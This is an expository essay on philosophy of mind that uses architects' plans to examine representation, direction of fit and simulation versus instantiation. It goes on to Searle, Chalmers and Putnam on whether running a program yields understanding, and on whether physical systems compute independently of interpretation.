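# The difference between a blueprint and a building: representation, understanding and the intentionality of machines

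## How does a description differ from the thing it describes?

A representation stands for something else and can do so correctly or incorrectly. Maps, sentences, photographs and architects' plans are representations, and most philosophers and psychologists also count beliefs and perceptions. Since the first computers, people have disagreed about whether a machine can have representations of its own, so that something inside it is about the world in the way that a thought about Paris is about Paris. Those who deny it often argue that a computer handles descriptions, and that a description is different from the thing it describes. Nobody can live in an architect's drawing of a house, however detailed it is. In the same way, they say, a machine that runs a description of thinking, even a complete one, does not thereby think about anything.

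The contrast is sound within limits, which depend on what a description is and how it relates to the thing it describes. An architect's plan is a convenient first example because everyone agrees that it represents something without having a mind.

### Vehicle, content and target

On a plan at a scale of 1:50, a line 4 cm long stands for a wall of 2 m. The line is ink on paper, so it can't bear a load or keep out rain. Philosophers who write about representation distinguish between the vehicle, the content and the target. The vehicle is the physical item that represents, here the ink line on this particular sheet. The content is what the vehicle represents as being the case, here that a straight wall 2 m long runs between these two corners. The target is whatever someone applies the representation to on a given occasion, such as the wall a bricklayer is about to build on plot 7.

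A representation's vehicle, content and target can vary independently. A file on a phone can carry the same content as the printed sheet in a different vehicle. A developer who builds one design on plots 7 and 8 applies a single content to two targets. Only some of a vehicle's properties affect its content. Nelson Goodman, an American philosopher whose *Languages of Art* (1968) is still the standard starting point for such questions, compared a drawing by Hokusai with an electrocardiogram. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Goodman's Aesthetics* (2005), the two might consist of the same marks, yet a doctor attends only to relative distances along the line, while in the drawing its thickness and colour matter too. On a construction drawing, even length may not matter. Bafna (2008), in *How architectural drawings work*, mentions the standing instruction to builders to read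 a dimension from the written figure and never to measure it off the sheet. This avoids errors from copying, since a photocopier that shrinks the page by two per cent shortens a 4 cm line to 3.92 cm but leaves the figure "2000 mm" unchanged.

A representation can be wrong only if it has both a content, which is what it represents, and a target, which is what it is applied to. Suppose a buyer stands in the house on plot 9, where the wall measures 2.2 m, and consults the floor plan for plot 7 by mistake. The line on the plan still represents a wall of 2 m, so it misrepresents the wall in front of her. The philosopher Robert Cummins stressed the distinction between content and target in the 1990s to account for this kind of error. If the line meant whichever wall the reader compared it with, it would fit every wall and give no information about any of them.

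A representation can also have content when its object doesn't exist. Ludwig Mies van der Rohe's drawings for a Brick Country House, from the early 1920s, are famous among architects, but nobody ever built the house. The plan of the upper floor is missing, and Bafna points out that the surviving plan and the perspective view disagree even about the parts they both show, so no single building could match them both. Goodman dealt with such cases by distinguishing two senses of "a picture of a unicorn". In one sense, the phrase relates a picture to an animal, and no picture is related to a unicorn in this way because there are no unicorns. In the other, it classifies the picture by its content, as a unicorn-picture rather than a horse-picture.

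Intentionality, or aboutness, is the property of being about something or directed at it. The technical term does not refer specifically to intending to act. Franz Brentano, who taught philosophy in Vienna, revived it from medieval sources in 1874. He observed that thinking and hoping always have an object, which need not exist. A child can look for a unicorn, for example, although kicking one would require it to exist. Brentano also claimed that this directedness distinguishes the mental from the physical, because all mental phenomena have it and no physical ones do. Plans seem to be a counterexample, because they are physical objects and are clearly about houses. The usual reply is that a plan has only derived intentionality, which comes from the people who draw and read it, while a thought has original intentionality, which does not depend on anyone's interpretation.

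### Syntax and semantics

A plan follows rules of syntax, which cover the form and handling of symbols, and rules of semantics, which cover what the symbols mean. Rapaport (2005), in *Implementation is semantic interpretation*, defines syntax as the study of relations among the symbols of a formal system, and semantics as the study of relations between that system and another domain that gives the symbols their interpretation. On a plan, the rule that a door symbol has to sit in a gap between two wall lines is syntactic, and the rule that the quarter-circle beside the gap shows which way the door swings is semantic.

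Whether a drawing follows the rules of drafting is independent of whether it is accurate. It can follow every rule and give the wrong length for every wall, or be a napkin sketch that breaks most of the rules and gives every length correctly. More important for the question about machines, a device can follow rules of form without access to what the forms mean. A drafting program can check coordinates to flag a door symbol in the middle of a room, and it would do the same if the drawing were an abstract wallpaper pattern. Bafna observes that a mechanical procedure could in principle turn a drawing's specifications directly into building instructions, without any agent on the site who can picture the result. Laser cutters and 3D printers already work roughly this way.

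### Why resemblance is not enough

Goodman thought it badly mistaken to say that a plan represents a house by looking like it, or even by sharing its proportions. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Depiction* (2017) sets out his argument. If representing consisted in resembling, the two relations would have the same logical properties, but resemblance is reflexive and symmetric, and representation is neither. Resemblance is reflexive because everything resembles itself to the highest degree, whereas a plan does not normally represent itself. Resemblance is symmetric because if A resembles B, then B resembles A equally and in the same respects. The finished house does not represent the plan, even though each shares the other's proportions to the same extent.

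Goodman adds that a picture often resembles other pictures more closely than it resembles its subject. Two prints of the same plan are far more like each other than like a brick building, yet neither print is about the other. He concludes that resemblance "in any degree is no sufficient condition for representation". In *How Buildings Mean*, Goodman (1985) remarks that works of architecture, unlike paintings or novels, seldom describe or portray anything. Two neighbouring houses built from the same drawings may match to the centimetre, but ordinarily neither represents the other.

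The argument is valid, but it refutes only the bare formula that A depicts B if and only if A appreciably resembles B, which no philosopher had actually proposed, according to the entry on depiction in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy. Charles Sanders Peirce, whose theory of signs Goodman had in view, did say that pictures signify by resembling their objects, but he also held that signification always involves a third item, a thought or translation that connects the sign to its object. Present-day defenders of resemblance use it only to explain what makes a portrait pictorial, and so different from a written description of the sitter. They leave another part of the theory to explain what makes the portrait a representation in the first place. The encyclopedia compares this to the word "now". The word refers to a time, and that relation is neither symmetric nor reflexive, yet simultaneity,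 which is both, explains which time the word refers to.

John Hyman's account of depiction relies on both resemblance and the painter's intention. Hyman calls the outline that an object presents from a given point of view its occlusion shape. A round coin seen at an angle, for example, has an elliptical occlusion shape. He argues that a patch on the surface of a picture has exactly the occlusion shape of whatever it depicts, as a matter of optics and regardless of the viewer's psychology. But this principle explains only how a picture presents its object. Ivan Kramskoy painted Tolstoy dark-haired and seated, while Ilya Repin painted him grey and standing, and the shapes on the canvases don't explain why both are portraits of the same man. To explain that, Hyman looks mainly to the painter's intention. *Depiction and Convention* defends a similar position, agreeing with Goodman that pictures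 and language are closely analogous but rejecting his inference that pictures do not work by resemblance.

Both parties can therefore accept that resemblance alone never makes a representation, and this matters for machines. Suppose an engineer finds a pattern of numbers in a computer's memory with the same structure as a town's street map. The pattern resembles the map, but whether it represents the town depends on other facts about the pattern, and theories of what fixes content differ on which facts those are.

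### Plans as notation

Goodman's positive account begins with whole systems of symbols, since on his view nothing is a symbol on its own. A system has a stock of characters, syntactic rules for forming and combining them, and semantic rules that connect them to a field of reference. He called a system a "notation" only if it meets five conditions. The first two are that each mark must belong to no more than one character, and that it must be possible, in principle, to tell which one. An ungraduated thermometer fails the second condition, because between any two heights of the mercury there is always another that might count as a different reading. The other three conditions concern reference. Each character must refer to a single class of things, no two classes may overlap, and it must be possible to tell which character refers to a given thing. The English alphabet meets the first two conditions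 well enough, but English fails on reference, because "cape" means both a headland and a garment, and the same person can be a man and a doctor. Pictures fail the conditions on both marks and reference.

A work whose notation meets the conditions can be copied and performed repeatedly without losing its identity. A musical score in standard notation fixes which performances belong to the work, and in principle one can recover the score from any of them. Goodman called the relation of performance to score compliance, and he applied it strictly. A brilliant performance with a single wrong note is not an instance of the work, even though a dreary one with every note in place is. He knew that musicians do not talk this way and did not propose that they should.

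On Goodman's view, architects' plans are "something quite close to a notational system", according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry on him. Houses on different sites, even with some differences in materials, are instances of one work if they correspond to the same plan, much as orchestras in Oslo and Lima can play the same symphony. Most designs are built only once, but *Architecture as performance* (Wilder, 2021) cites Goodman's answer that the number of compliant buildings makes no difference to the kind of work a design is.

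Goodman stopped short of a full equation, though, and called architecture "a mixed and transitional case", partly because the art began with unique buildings and the history of the particular building still has some importance. Another complication is that an architect's papers include both specifications in ordinary words and numbers and renderings that show a client how the place will look. The renderings are sketches, which are furthest from notation in Goodman's scheme. Bafna states the doctrine with less qualification, treating construction drawings as notations, and adds that Goodman let a plan with labels and measurements function as a "script", a looser category that includes poems.

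The ambition to put a whole building on paper is also fairly recent. Carpo (2013), in *Craftsman to Draftsman*, credits it to Leon Battista Alberti, who argued in a treatise of about 1452 that architects should draw and workmen should build, so the drawings had to contain the entire building and nothing else. Medieval masons had settled much of the design on site, through argument and instruction. Carpo thinks Alberti's programme changed the profession but cannot be fully carried out, because the drawings would have to specify the door knobs, the carpet colours, the make of the window glass and ultimately every atom. Architects and contractors start to haggle long before that level of detail.

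A plan is a plan of a house in the precise sense that the house complies with it. This doesn't make the plan any more like a house, and reference runs only from the plan to the buildings that comply with it. Rapaport lists a house and its blueprint, a performance and its score, and a running process and its computer program as cases of one relation, implementation. In each case, something realises an abstract structure in a medium, which for a house is bricks and mortar.

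Goodman's theory explains how symbols refer once a system is in force, but not how particular marks came to be attached to particular things. He acknowledged this large gap and left it to anthropologists and historians. That is reasonable for plans, since draughtsmen settled on their conventions and someone could write the history. It is much less satisfying for a brain, or for a machine whose internal codes no one ever agreed on.

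### Direction of fit

Suppose the plan specifies a 2 m wall and the bricklayer builds it at 2.2 m, so the wall is wrong. Now suppose a surveyor measures the finished wall carelessly and draws it as 2 m. The discrepancy is the same 20 cm, but this time the drawing is wrong. The plan and the surveyor's drawing could be identical, have the same content and represent the same wall. They differ in whether the drawing or the wall is at fault when the two don't match, which philosophers call the direction of fit.

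Elizabeth Anscombe gave the best-known illustration in 1957. A man goes round a shop with a shopping list, and a detective follows him, writing down what the man puts in his basket. The two lists may end up identical. If the man's list says "butter" but he comes home with margarine, the mistake is in what he did, and he can't correct it by crossing out "butter". If the detective writes "butter" when the man has bought margarine, the mistake is in the record, and the detective should cross the word out.

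Mental states divide in a similar way. Beliefs and perceptions are like the survey. When they don't match the world, they are false or illusory, and the belief should change. Intentions are like the plan. Someone who intends to be home by six and arrives at seven has failed to carry out her intention, but the intention wasn't false. The same drawing can serve as a plan at one time and a survey at another. Wilder describes how Sigurd Lewerentz kept revising his design for the church in Klippan, in southern Sweden, during construction, and many of the drawings date from after the first phases of building. Lewerentz had worked out dimensions for a larger brick than the one that arrived, which is partly why the mortar joints are unusually wide. An architect who finds such a mismatch can demand that the builders correct the wall, or he can amend the drawing to record the wall as built, in which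 case the drawing now serves as a survey.

"Correct or incorrect" means something different for different representations because their direction of fit determines whether a mismatch is the fault of the representation or of the thing it represents. Correspondence alone can't identify which is at fault, because if one pattern corresponds to another, the second also corresponds to the first. So anyone who claims that an internal state of a machine represents the world needs to explain what would make that state wrong, as well as what it matches.

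### The map and the territory

Alfred Korzybski, a Polish-American writer who founded a school of thought called general semantics in the early 1930s, remarked that "the map is not the territory." He believed that people constantly confuse words and abstractions with the things they stand for, and that this leads to much faulty reasoning. He still thought a good map was useful, because its structure is similar to that of the territory.

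His remark combines two facts about maps: they leave things out, as Alberti's successors discovered about drawings, and they are different objects from the land they show. Only the first is a matter of degree. Carpo imagines digital models so complete that they duplicate every aspect of a building, and compares them to the map in Borges's story that grows as large as the country. Such a model would leave nothing out, but it would still be a file, and the family could not live in it. This is why opponents of machine thought can grant a complete description of a mind and still object.

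Korzybski's remark that a map is not the territory rules out inferring that a machine contains X because it contains a description of X. That inference fails for houses, storms and stomachs, but it works for novels. Specifying a novel completely, letter by letter, means writing it out, and Goodman held that any inscription with the same spelling is an instance of the same work. He applied this even to the text produced by Pierre Menard, a Borges character who sets out to compose *Don Quixote* afresh, word for word. Korzybski's remark does not settle whether thinking is more like a house or a text in this respect.

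The remark is also not evidence against machines having representations. A person's belief about a house is not a house either, but it is still about the house. If a state could not be about an object distinct from itself, no human thought would be about anything outside the thinker's head. The blueprint argument needs a further premise that distinguishes the blueprint from the belief. The candidates are claims about where a representation's meaning comes from, or about what running a program can produce.

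### Programs, networks and language models

The oldest kind of machine in dispute is the programmed symbol system, in which a programmer chooses the symbols and writes explicit rules for changing them. Rapaport's example is a university program that keeps a record of each student's name, class, major, student number and grade average. The programmer meant the record to stand for a student, but the machine handles it by form alone, so the program would run as before if every field were consistently renamed with a meaningless code. Rapaport notes that the same program text also corresponds, through translation into machine language, to a pattern of bits in the hardware. Such a system contains both directions of fit. Its instructions are like the plan, since a computer that departs from them has malfunctioned, and its records are like the survey, since a wrong grade is an error in the file.

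A trained neural network has no such list of rules for its task. It consists of layers of simple units, each of which multiplies the numbers it receives by adjustable weights, adds up the results and passes the sum through a fixed function: output = f(w₁x₁ + … + wₙxₙ + b), where the x's are the inputs, the w's the weights and b a constant that training also adjusts. To build a network that estimates the length of walls from photographs, engineers show it thousands of photographs with known lengths. After each batch, a procedure works out how every weight contributed to the error and shifts it slightly to reduce the error. The engineers choose the layout, the examples and the measure of error, but they do not choose what any unit in the middle layers stands for, and usually they do not know. We therefore cannot ask them, as we could ask the programmer about the student record. If the numbers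 inside the network represent edges, corners or distances, something other than a designer's decision has to make that so.

A language model is a neural network trained to predict text. Software splits the text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and replaces each with a number. The network takes a sequence of these numbers and calculates a probability for every token that might come next. Developers set its weights by training it on an enormous quantity of writing, then usually train it further, with human ratings or with tasks whose answers a computer can check, so that it gives people useful answers. To produce a reply, the system picks a token, adds it to the sequence and repeats the process. Many current models also take images as input and can operate other software, but in the basic case a model takes in descriptions and produces more descriptions. Its output can be checked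 against the text it was trained on or against the world. A newly trained model that continues "The Great Wall of China is visible from" with "the Moon" may have predicted its training text very well, because people have often written that sentence, even though the claim is false.

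## When does running a description produce the thing described?

A weather service has a program that models storms over the North Sea. The program's text is a long list of instructions that someone could print out and leave in a drawer. Running it is a physical process, in which currents switch transistors and the computer gives off heat. The storm is air and water, perhaps hundreds of miles away. People who compare a computer to a blueprint usually have the text in mind, and the comparison fits the text well. It fits the running process less well, because each state of a running computer causes the next, while a drawing does nothing.

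In *A Computational Foundation for the Study of Cognition*, written in 1993, Chalmers (2012) uses this distinction against a short argument by the philosopher John Searle. Searle argues that running a program can't be sufficient for having a mind, because programs are purely syntactic, syntax is not sufficient for semantics, and minds have semantics. Chalmers answers that the program text is purely syntactic, but Searle's conclusion is about the process that runs it. In that process, voltages act on circuits much as neurons act on one another. He grants that nobody has yet explained how such a process comes to mean anything, and adds that the same is true of brains.

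A process runs, or implements, a program when its causes and effects match the program's steps. A retractable ballpoint pen implements a very small program. It has two states, point in and point out, and one rule, that a press takes it from either state to the other. The match has to cover what would happen as well as what does happen, so a jammed pen doesn't implement the program even if nobody ever presses it. (Whether such a match exists independently of anyone's description is a separate dispute.)

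A running program differs from a description on paper, but running a model of a storm still doesn't produce a storm. The conclusion that a running program can't think requires the further premise that thinking, like a storm, isn't produced by running a model of it.

### Searle's rainstorm

Searle (1980), in *Minds, Brains, and Programs*, argues that we have no more reason to expect a simulation of understanding to understand than to expect a simulated fire to burn down the neighbourhood or a simulated rainstorm to leave us drenched. On his account, a simulation needs only the right inputs and outputs and a program that turns one into the other. That is all a computer provides, whether it simulates fire, pain, love or thought, and he thinks it is the same mistake in each case to confuse simulation with duplication. This argument is separate from the paper's better-known Chinese Room, a thought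 experiment about a man who answers questions in Chinese by following rules for symbols he can't read.

Searle accepted that machines can think, since he regarded the brain as a machine, and he allowed that something else with the same causal powers could think too. But he denied that a program could supply those powers. He compared intentionality to lactation and photosynthesis, which depend on particular chemistry. A computer that runs through the formal steps of lactation produces no milk. He suspected that people believe a program could produce a mind because they are still dualists of a kind, who assume that the mind doesn't depend on any particular physical material.

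But we identify fire, rain and milk by what they are made of or by their physical effects, which a computer model leaves out. His examples therefore don't show what happens when someone simulates a process that we identify in another way.

### Simulations that are also real cases

Simulating a process means modelling it, while instantiating a process means being a real case of it. Some things do both. *From cacophony to hierarchy* (Chandaria, Muñoz Morán and colleagues, 2026) describes a program that copies the logic gates of a desk calculator. The program simulates a calculator, but it also really calculates, returning 4 when someone types 2 + 2. The paper also contrasts a digital tikka masala, which is not a real tikka masala, with digital currency, which is real currency.

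Searle wrote that a computer that prints "4" in reply to "2 plus 2 equals?" has no idea that "4" means 4, or that it means anything. Yet he also said that his adding machine "has calculating capacities, but no intentionality". The two remarks are consistent if calculating doesn't require knowing what the numerals mean. But then Searle has to allow that a simulated calculator calculates, so he can't appeal to a general rule that a simulation of a process is never an instance of it. He needs a reason to think that understanding, unlike calculating, is missing from a simulation.

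Searle's opponents need a better reason for the contrary view than that brains and computers both process information while rainstorms don't. Searle pointed out that "process information" is ambiguous. If it includes grasping what the information is about, as when a person thinks through a sum, then saying that a computer does it assumes the conclusion. If it means only taking something in, transforming it and putting something out, then stomachs and hurricanes process information too.

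### Chalmers's test

Chalmers offers a general way to tell when a simulation is a real case of what it simulates. His test uses a system's causal topology, which is the pattern of interaction among its parts, regardless of what the parts are made of or how the links between them work. Some changes leave this topology intact, such as moving or stretching the system, swapping a neuron for a chip that responds in the same way, or replacing a mechanical link in a telephone exchange with an electrical one. A property that survives every such change is an organisational invariant.

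Most properties of a system depend on more than its causal topology, the pattern of interaction among its parts. An aeroplane on the ground can have the same causal topology as it had in the air, but it is no longer flying. If someone gradually replaces the parts of a digestive system with pieces of metal that interact in the same pattern, at some point food no longer breaks down and digestion has stopped. A simulation with the right design shares its original's causal topology, so it has the properties that depend only on that topology, called organisational invariants, and merely models the rest. The design matters because a program that matches only the original's outputs may be organised quite differently inside.

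Applied to six processes, the test gives these results:

| Process | What it takes | Does causal organisation suffice? | What a suitable simulation produces |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rain | Falling drops of water | No | A model of rain |
| Digestion | The chemical breakdown of food | No | A model of digestion |
| Addition | A procedure that leads from numerals to the numeral for their sum | Yes | A sum |
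| Chess | Legal moves by two sides in turn | Yes | A game of chess |
| Route-finding | A search for a path through a network | Yes, for the path | A path, which is a route through a town only if the network matches the streets |
| Understanding | Disputed | Disputed | Understanding, or a model of it |

A chess program clearly plays chess, just as an addition program clearly adds. Someone who loses to a chess program on her phone has lost a game of chess, even without a physical board or pieces. Route-finding is less clear. The program searches for a short path through numbered junctions, and it would do exactly the same if the numbers stood for joints in a system of pipes. So whether the result is a way to the station depends on the town as well as the program.

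Understanding may also depend partly on the outside world. Chalmers makes an exception for knowledge, and on some accounts for belief. A woman who knows that the shop is open stops knowing it when the shop closes, even if nothing in her head has changed. He therefore claims only that the right computation would contribute as much as a brain does, with the environment supplying the rest. If understanding a remark about Paris requires some connection with Paris, causal organisation can't guarantee that understanding in either a machine or a person.

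### Is the mind an organisational invariant?

Chalmers argues separately for two kinds of mental property. One kind, which he calls psychological, includes learning, perception and belief. Following the philosophers David Armstrong and David Lewis, he defines these properties by their causal roles, so a belief is whatever state arises in the right circumstances and combines with other states in the right way to produce behaviour. If that is correct, a system with the same causal topology as a believer has the same beliefs, provided its environment is suitable. Searle would reject the definition. He holds that the belief that it is raining is defined by its content, meaning what would make it true, and that no formal pattern determines that content. The disagreement is therefore now about what belief is, rather than about simulation.

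Chalmers uses a thought experiment called "dancing qualia" to argue that conscious experience depends on causal organisation alone. Suppose that a brain and a silicon system have the same causal organisation but different experiences. We could turn one into the other by replacing neurons with chips a few at a time. Somewhere in the series there must be two systems that differ in less than a tenth of their parts and yet have different experiences, say of red and of blue. Suppose we then install the silicon version of the differing circuit beside the neural one, with a switch between them. Each flip of the switch changes the person's experience between red and blue. But her causal organisation stays the same, and so do her behaviour and dispositions, so she can't report or even notice the change. Chalmers finds this absurd and so rejects the idea that two systems with the same causal organisation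 could have different experiences.

### Houses, hearts and furnaces

Rapaport's account of implementation gives a different reason to doubt the blueprint comparison. A process implements a program in a computer, just as a house implements a blueprint in bricks and mortar. The medium always adds details that the abstract structure leaves open. For example, the definition of a "stack", a store in which items are added and removed only at the top, doesn't specify what happens when the store is full, so the programmer has to decide. Rapaport thinks that brains and computers could both implement the same abstract structure of a mind.

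If this is right, the usual comparison wrongly groups the running computer with the drawings instead of the houses. Rapaport goes further and treats simulation as a kind of implementation. In his example of a university's records, the bits in the machine simulate a student, and he says they therefore implement the student in the medium of the computer.

The student example also shows the limits of Rapaport's account. The bits have a name, a major and a grade average, but they don't attend lectures. They implement only some of the facts about the student. Similarly, a model-maker can implement an architect's plan in cardboard, with every room in its proper place, but nobody can live in the result. Implementing an abstract description of something produces a real case of it only if the description includes everything required to be one. Rapaport's account classes a running program as an implementation,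 like a building, but leaves open whether it is a real case of the thing described or only a model of it.

In *The Causal Topography of Cognition*, a reply to Chalmers, Harnad (2012) argues in effect that running a description does not produce the thing described. He accepts that computation can explain almost any causal system, including a furnace, but a simulated furnace can heat only a simulated house. He rejects the idea that a computer shares the causal structure of what it models. The real causes in a simulation of the solar system are those of computer hardware executing an algorithm, and no simulated planet actually orbits or pulls on another. The model corresponds to the planets only formally, just as the equation x² + y² = r² describes the shape of a circle but is not itself round.

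Harnad does not insist that understanding requires neurons. He notes that a synthetic heart can pump blood, whereas a computational heart only simulates pumping and can't pump anything. This leaves room for the view that understanding might be possible in many materials and still require more than the right program. That view is easy to miss if the only options considered are brain tissue and programs.

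Chalmers agrees that simulating a furnace or a heart doesn't produce one, so these examples don't count against him. Harnad's case depends on his reason for grouping cognition with them. He argues that everyone can see that simulated planets don't move, but cognition is visible only to the one who has it, so a simulation that lacked it could look complete. He makes the same point about Chalmers's dancing qualia thought experiment. Chalmers stipulates that the switch changes nothing in the person's behaviour or functional organisation. Harnad says this means no one could detect a change in feeling, but it doesn't show that the feeling stayed the same.

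The thought experiment rules out any reportable difference, but Harnad is right that it doesn't rule out every difference. However, his alternative allows a person's experience to come and go while her sincere judgements about it stay the same, which makes it hard to see how anyone's judgements could be evidence about experience at all. He also claims only that some physical dynamics may be essential to cognition, and doesn't identify anything that understanding requires in the way a furnace requires heat.

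### Which level of organisation matters?

Papers published in 2026 have restated the dispute, mostly for phenomenal consciousness, which a state has if there is something it is like to be in it. Much of the reasoning also applies to understanding. Chandaria and colleagues start from the work of the vision scientist David Marr, who distinguished between the task a system performs, the algorithm it uses, and the physical parts that carry out the algorithm. Each description leaves out some detail from the one below, so different algorithms can perform the same task, and different arrangements of matter can run the same algorithm.

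Chandaria and colleagues then ask for the coarsest description that still includes everything relevant to the property in question, which they call the critical level. A simulation preserves calculation because the algorithm, or even the task, is enough to capture it. A simulated hurricane leaves out the physical parts that are essential to a real one. Theories of consciousness differ on where the critical level lies. A strict behaviourist needs only the inputs and outputs, a computational functionalist needs the algorithm, and a biological naturalist needs some of the physical detail of living brains. Chandaria and colleagues conclude that Searle's rainstorm example relies on an answer to this question that he doesn't argue for. In their illustrative calculations, the probability that current language models are conscious runs from below 0.01 to about 0.8, depending on how one reads the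 evidence and how much weight one gives each level. They warn that this range measures sensitivity to assumptions and is not an estimate.

Kanai and Ma (2026), in *Intrinsic Computational Functionalism and Simulated Consciousness*, explain why matching inputs and outputs may not be enough. Their example is a machine with two stored bits, x and y, and an input bit u. Its output is x, and at each step it applies the rules

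x′ = y and y′ = x ⊕ u,

where the prime marks the new value, and ⊕ gives 1 when exactly one of the two bits is 1. If both bits start at 0 and the inputs are 1, 0 and 1, the output runs 0, 0, 1, 0, counting the starting value. A lookup table that lists the correct output for every sequence of inputs would give the same answers. But suppose an engineer reaches into the original machine and sets y to 1. The next output is then 1, and the change can affect later steps as well. An ordinary lookup table has no part that she could set in the same way, because nothing in it does the job of y.

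Kanai and Ma therefore require a simulation to match the original's internal responses to interventions, using states that belong to the machine itself and not to an observer's labelling. Their main result is that if a property of a conscious brain depends only on this internal organisation, a simulation with the same organisation has the property too. They acknowledge that the proof follows almost immediately from the definitions. They use the result to ask critics either to name the organisation that the simulation lacks or to deny that consciousness depends on organisation of this kind. Supporters of integrated information theory, which ties consciousness to the cause-and-effect structure of the physical hardware, answer that a digital computer could simulate a brain's functions perfectly without having that structure.

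In *Position*, Bekkers and Ciaunica (2026) repeat Searle's objection, using the example of a simulated kidney that filters no blood, and say what they think is missing. In their view, a subject of experience must be a living system that continually produces its own components and so maintains a boundary between itself and its surroundings. A data centre doesn't meet this requirement because, although it uses energy, it doesn't produce its own components. They derive the requirement from a metaphysical theory in which experience is fundamental and living bodies are how subjects appear from outside. A reader who rejects that theory can accept their point about the kidney and still ask why a mind should need to produce its own parts.

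### What the slogan proves

"Simulation is not duplication" is true if duplicating a thing means reproducing its physical make-up as well as its organisation, which is how Kanai and Ma use the word. But a simulated calculator isn't a duplicate in that sense either, because it has no plastic keys, and it still adds. A simulation can therefore be a real case of something without duplicating it, so the slogan alone isn't enough to show that a simulation of understanding lacks understanding.

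We can't conclude that a machine understands merely because someone built it to give the answers an understanding person would give, since it could match those answers and share nothing else with the person. Chalmers agrees that behaviour is a weak foundation for claims about minds. His argument, if it succeeds, shows that a program that reproduces a brain's causal organisation in enough detail would suffice for a mind. Developers, however, fit language models to text people have written, which is a product of human brains but not a record of how those brains work. So even if Chalmers is right about simulated brains, a language model could understand nothing, though it could also understand something without simulating a brain.

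## Does a machine compute by itself, or only under someone's description?

Chalmers's case for machine minds depends on there being a fact about which program a machine is running. There seems to be such a fact about a laptop, because engineers decided which voltages count as 1 and which as 0 and built the circuits to suit. Some philosophers conclude that a machine computes only relative to such a decision, much as a line on a plan stands for a wall only because draughtsmen use it that way. If they are right, running a program can't produce a mind, because somebody with a mind has to interpret the machine before it counts as running a program.

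### Computation as a mapping

The standard account of implementation uses a mapping, a rule f that assigns an abstract state of the program to each physical state of the system. Suppose the laws of physics take the system from state p to state p′, and the program's rules lead from A to A′. The system carries out that step of the program if

f(p) = A and f(p′) = A′.

For the retractable pen, p is the arrangement of spring and cartridge with the point in, and p′ is the arrangement with the point out. Someone who wants to know the program's next state can press the pen and look, or note its present state and consult the rule. If the pen implements the program, she gets the same answer both ways.

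This definition does not restrict the choice of f. In *Representation and Reality* (1988), Hilary Putnam used that freedom to argue against the view that mental states are states of a program, a view he had done more than any other philosopher to establish in the 1960s.

Suppose a rock is warming in the sun, so that its exact physical state never repeats, and call its states at four successive minutes r₁, r₂, r₃ and r₄. The program has two states, A and B, and its rules lead from A to B and from B back to A. Now choose these labels:

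f(r₁) = A, f(r₂) = B, f(r₃) = A, f(r₄) = B.

The rock goes through A, B, A, B, as the rules require. A longer run needs only a longer list of labels. Putnam concluded that almost any physical object implements every finite-state automaton, meaning every machine with a limited number of internal states, over a given stretch of time. Searle similarly said that his wall could count as running WordStar, a word processor popular in the 1980s.

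Searle's claim about the wall goes further than his Chinese Room argument. In that argument, he accepted that a computer manipulates symbols but denied that it understands them. By 1992 he held that even the symbols are not part of the machine's physics, because the same physical states can be interpreted in incompatible ways.

If the right program is enough for consciousness, and a rock runs every program, then the rock is conscious. In *From Maps to Metabolism*, Bishop and Nasuto (2026) use this conclusion, which Bishop calls "Dancing with Pixies", to reject the claim that the right program is enough. The conclusion could equally suggest that the definition of implementation is too easy to satisfy, as Chalmers argues.

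### What the rock would have done

Chalmers objects that Putnam checked only what the rock happened to do. As with the jammed pen, what would have happened otherwise also matters. Suppose the program takes taps as input. Each tap switches it between A and B, and without a tap it stays in its current state. If someone taps the warming rock once a minute, the labels A, B, A, B still fit everything that happens. But without the first tap, the sun would still have warmed the rock to a state almost indistinguishable from r₂, which is labeled B, while the rules require A. A working pen passes this test because it stays as it is when nobody presses it.

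A labeller could search for some microscopic difference between the tapped and the untapped rock and attach the missing A to it. Chalmers makes this much harder with a further requirement. The states of most programs have many parts, such as the cells of a spreadsheet, and each part must correspond to its own part of the physical system, normally a separate region. So instead of labelling the state of the whole rock, she has to find a region for each cell, and those regions have to affect one another according to the program's rules, whatever values they start with.

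Chalmers estimates how hard it is for a physical system to implement a program whose state has 1,000 parts, each with 10 possible values. The program has 10¹⁰⁰⁰ possible overall states, and its rules specify what follows each one. He puts the chance that an arbitrary set of physical states would behave correctly at less than one in 10¹⁰⁰⁰ raised to the power 10¹⁰⁰⁰. The figure is only an illustration, since it assumes that physical states follow one another at random, and he admits that nobody can rule out protons having an infinitely rich inner structure. Even so, the estimate leaves the burden of proof with anyone who claims that a wall runs a word processor.

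Chalmers concedes that most physical systems run the simple cycle A, B, A, B, and that a modified version of Putnam's argument works for programs that take no input. He thinks this shows only that such programs are too simple to describe a mind. An object can also run several programs at once, as a desktop computer runs a text editor and a clock. But Chalmers denies that everything runs every program, and the example of the rock gives no reason to think he is wrong.

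### One circuit, two functions

A smaller problem survives his reply. Bishop and Nasuto present it with an example from a 2013 paper by Spencer and colleagues. A circuit has two inputs and one output, and the output is at 5 volts when both inputs are at 5 volts, and at 0 volts otherwise. If the high voltage counts as 1, the circuit computes AND, whose output is 1 only when both inputs are 1:

| Input 1 | Input 2 | Output |
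|---|---|---|
| 0 V = 0 | 0 V = 0 | 0 V = 0 |
| 0 V = 0 | 5 V = 1 | 0 V = 0 |
| 5 V = 1 | 0 V = 0 | 0 V = 0 |
| 5 V = 1 | 5 V = 1 | 5 V = 1 |

If the low voltage counts as 1, the same circuit computes OR, whose output is 1 when at least one input is 1:

| Input 1 | Input 2 | Output |
|---|---|---|
| 0 V = 1 | 0 V = 1 | 0 V = 1 |
| 0 V = 1 | 5 V = 0 | 0 V = 1 |
| 5 V = 0 | 0 V = 1 | 0 V = 1 |
| 5 V = 0 | 5 V = 0 | 5 V = 0 |

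Both readings pass Chalmers's test. On either reading, the circuit gives the right output for all four input combinations, including any that nobody ever tries, and each wire is a separate part of the system. So nothing about the circuit alone makes it an AND gate rather than an OR gate. Engineers use both conventions, which they call positive and negative logic.

But the labeller has far less freedom here than she had with Putnam's rock. The output is high in only one of the four rows, so however she labels it, one row will differ from the other three. Even if she labels each of the three wires separately, she can reach only eight of the sixteen possible functions of two inputs. She can't make the circuit compute "exactly one input is 1", for example, because that function has two 1s and two 0s in its output column.

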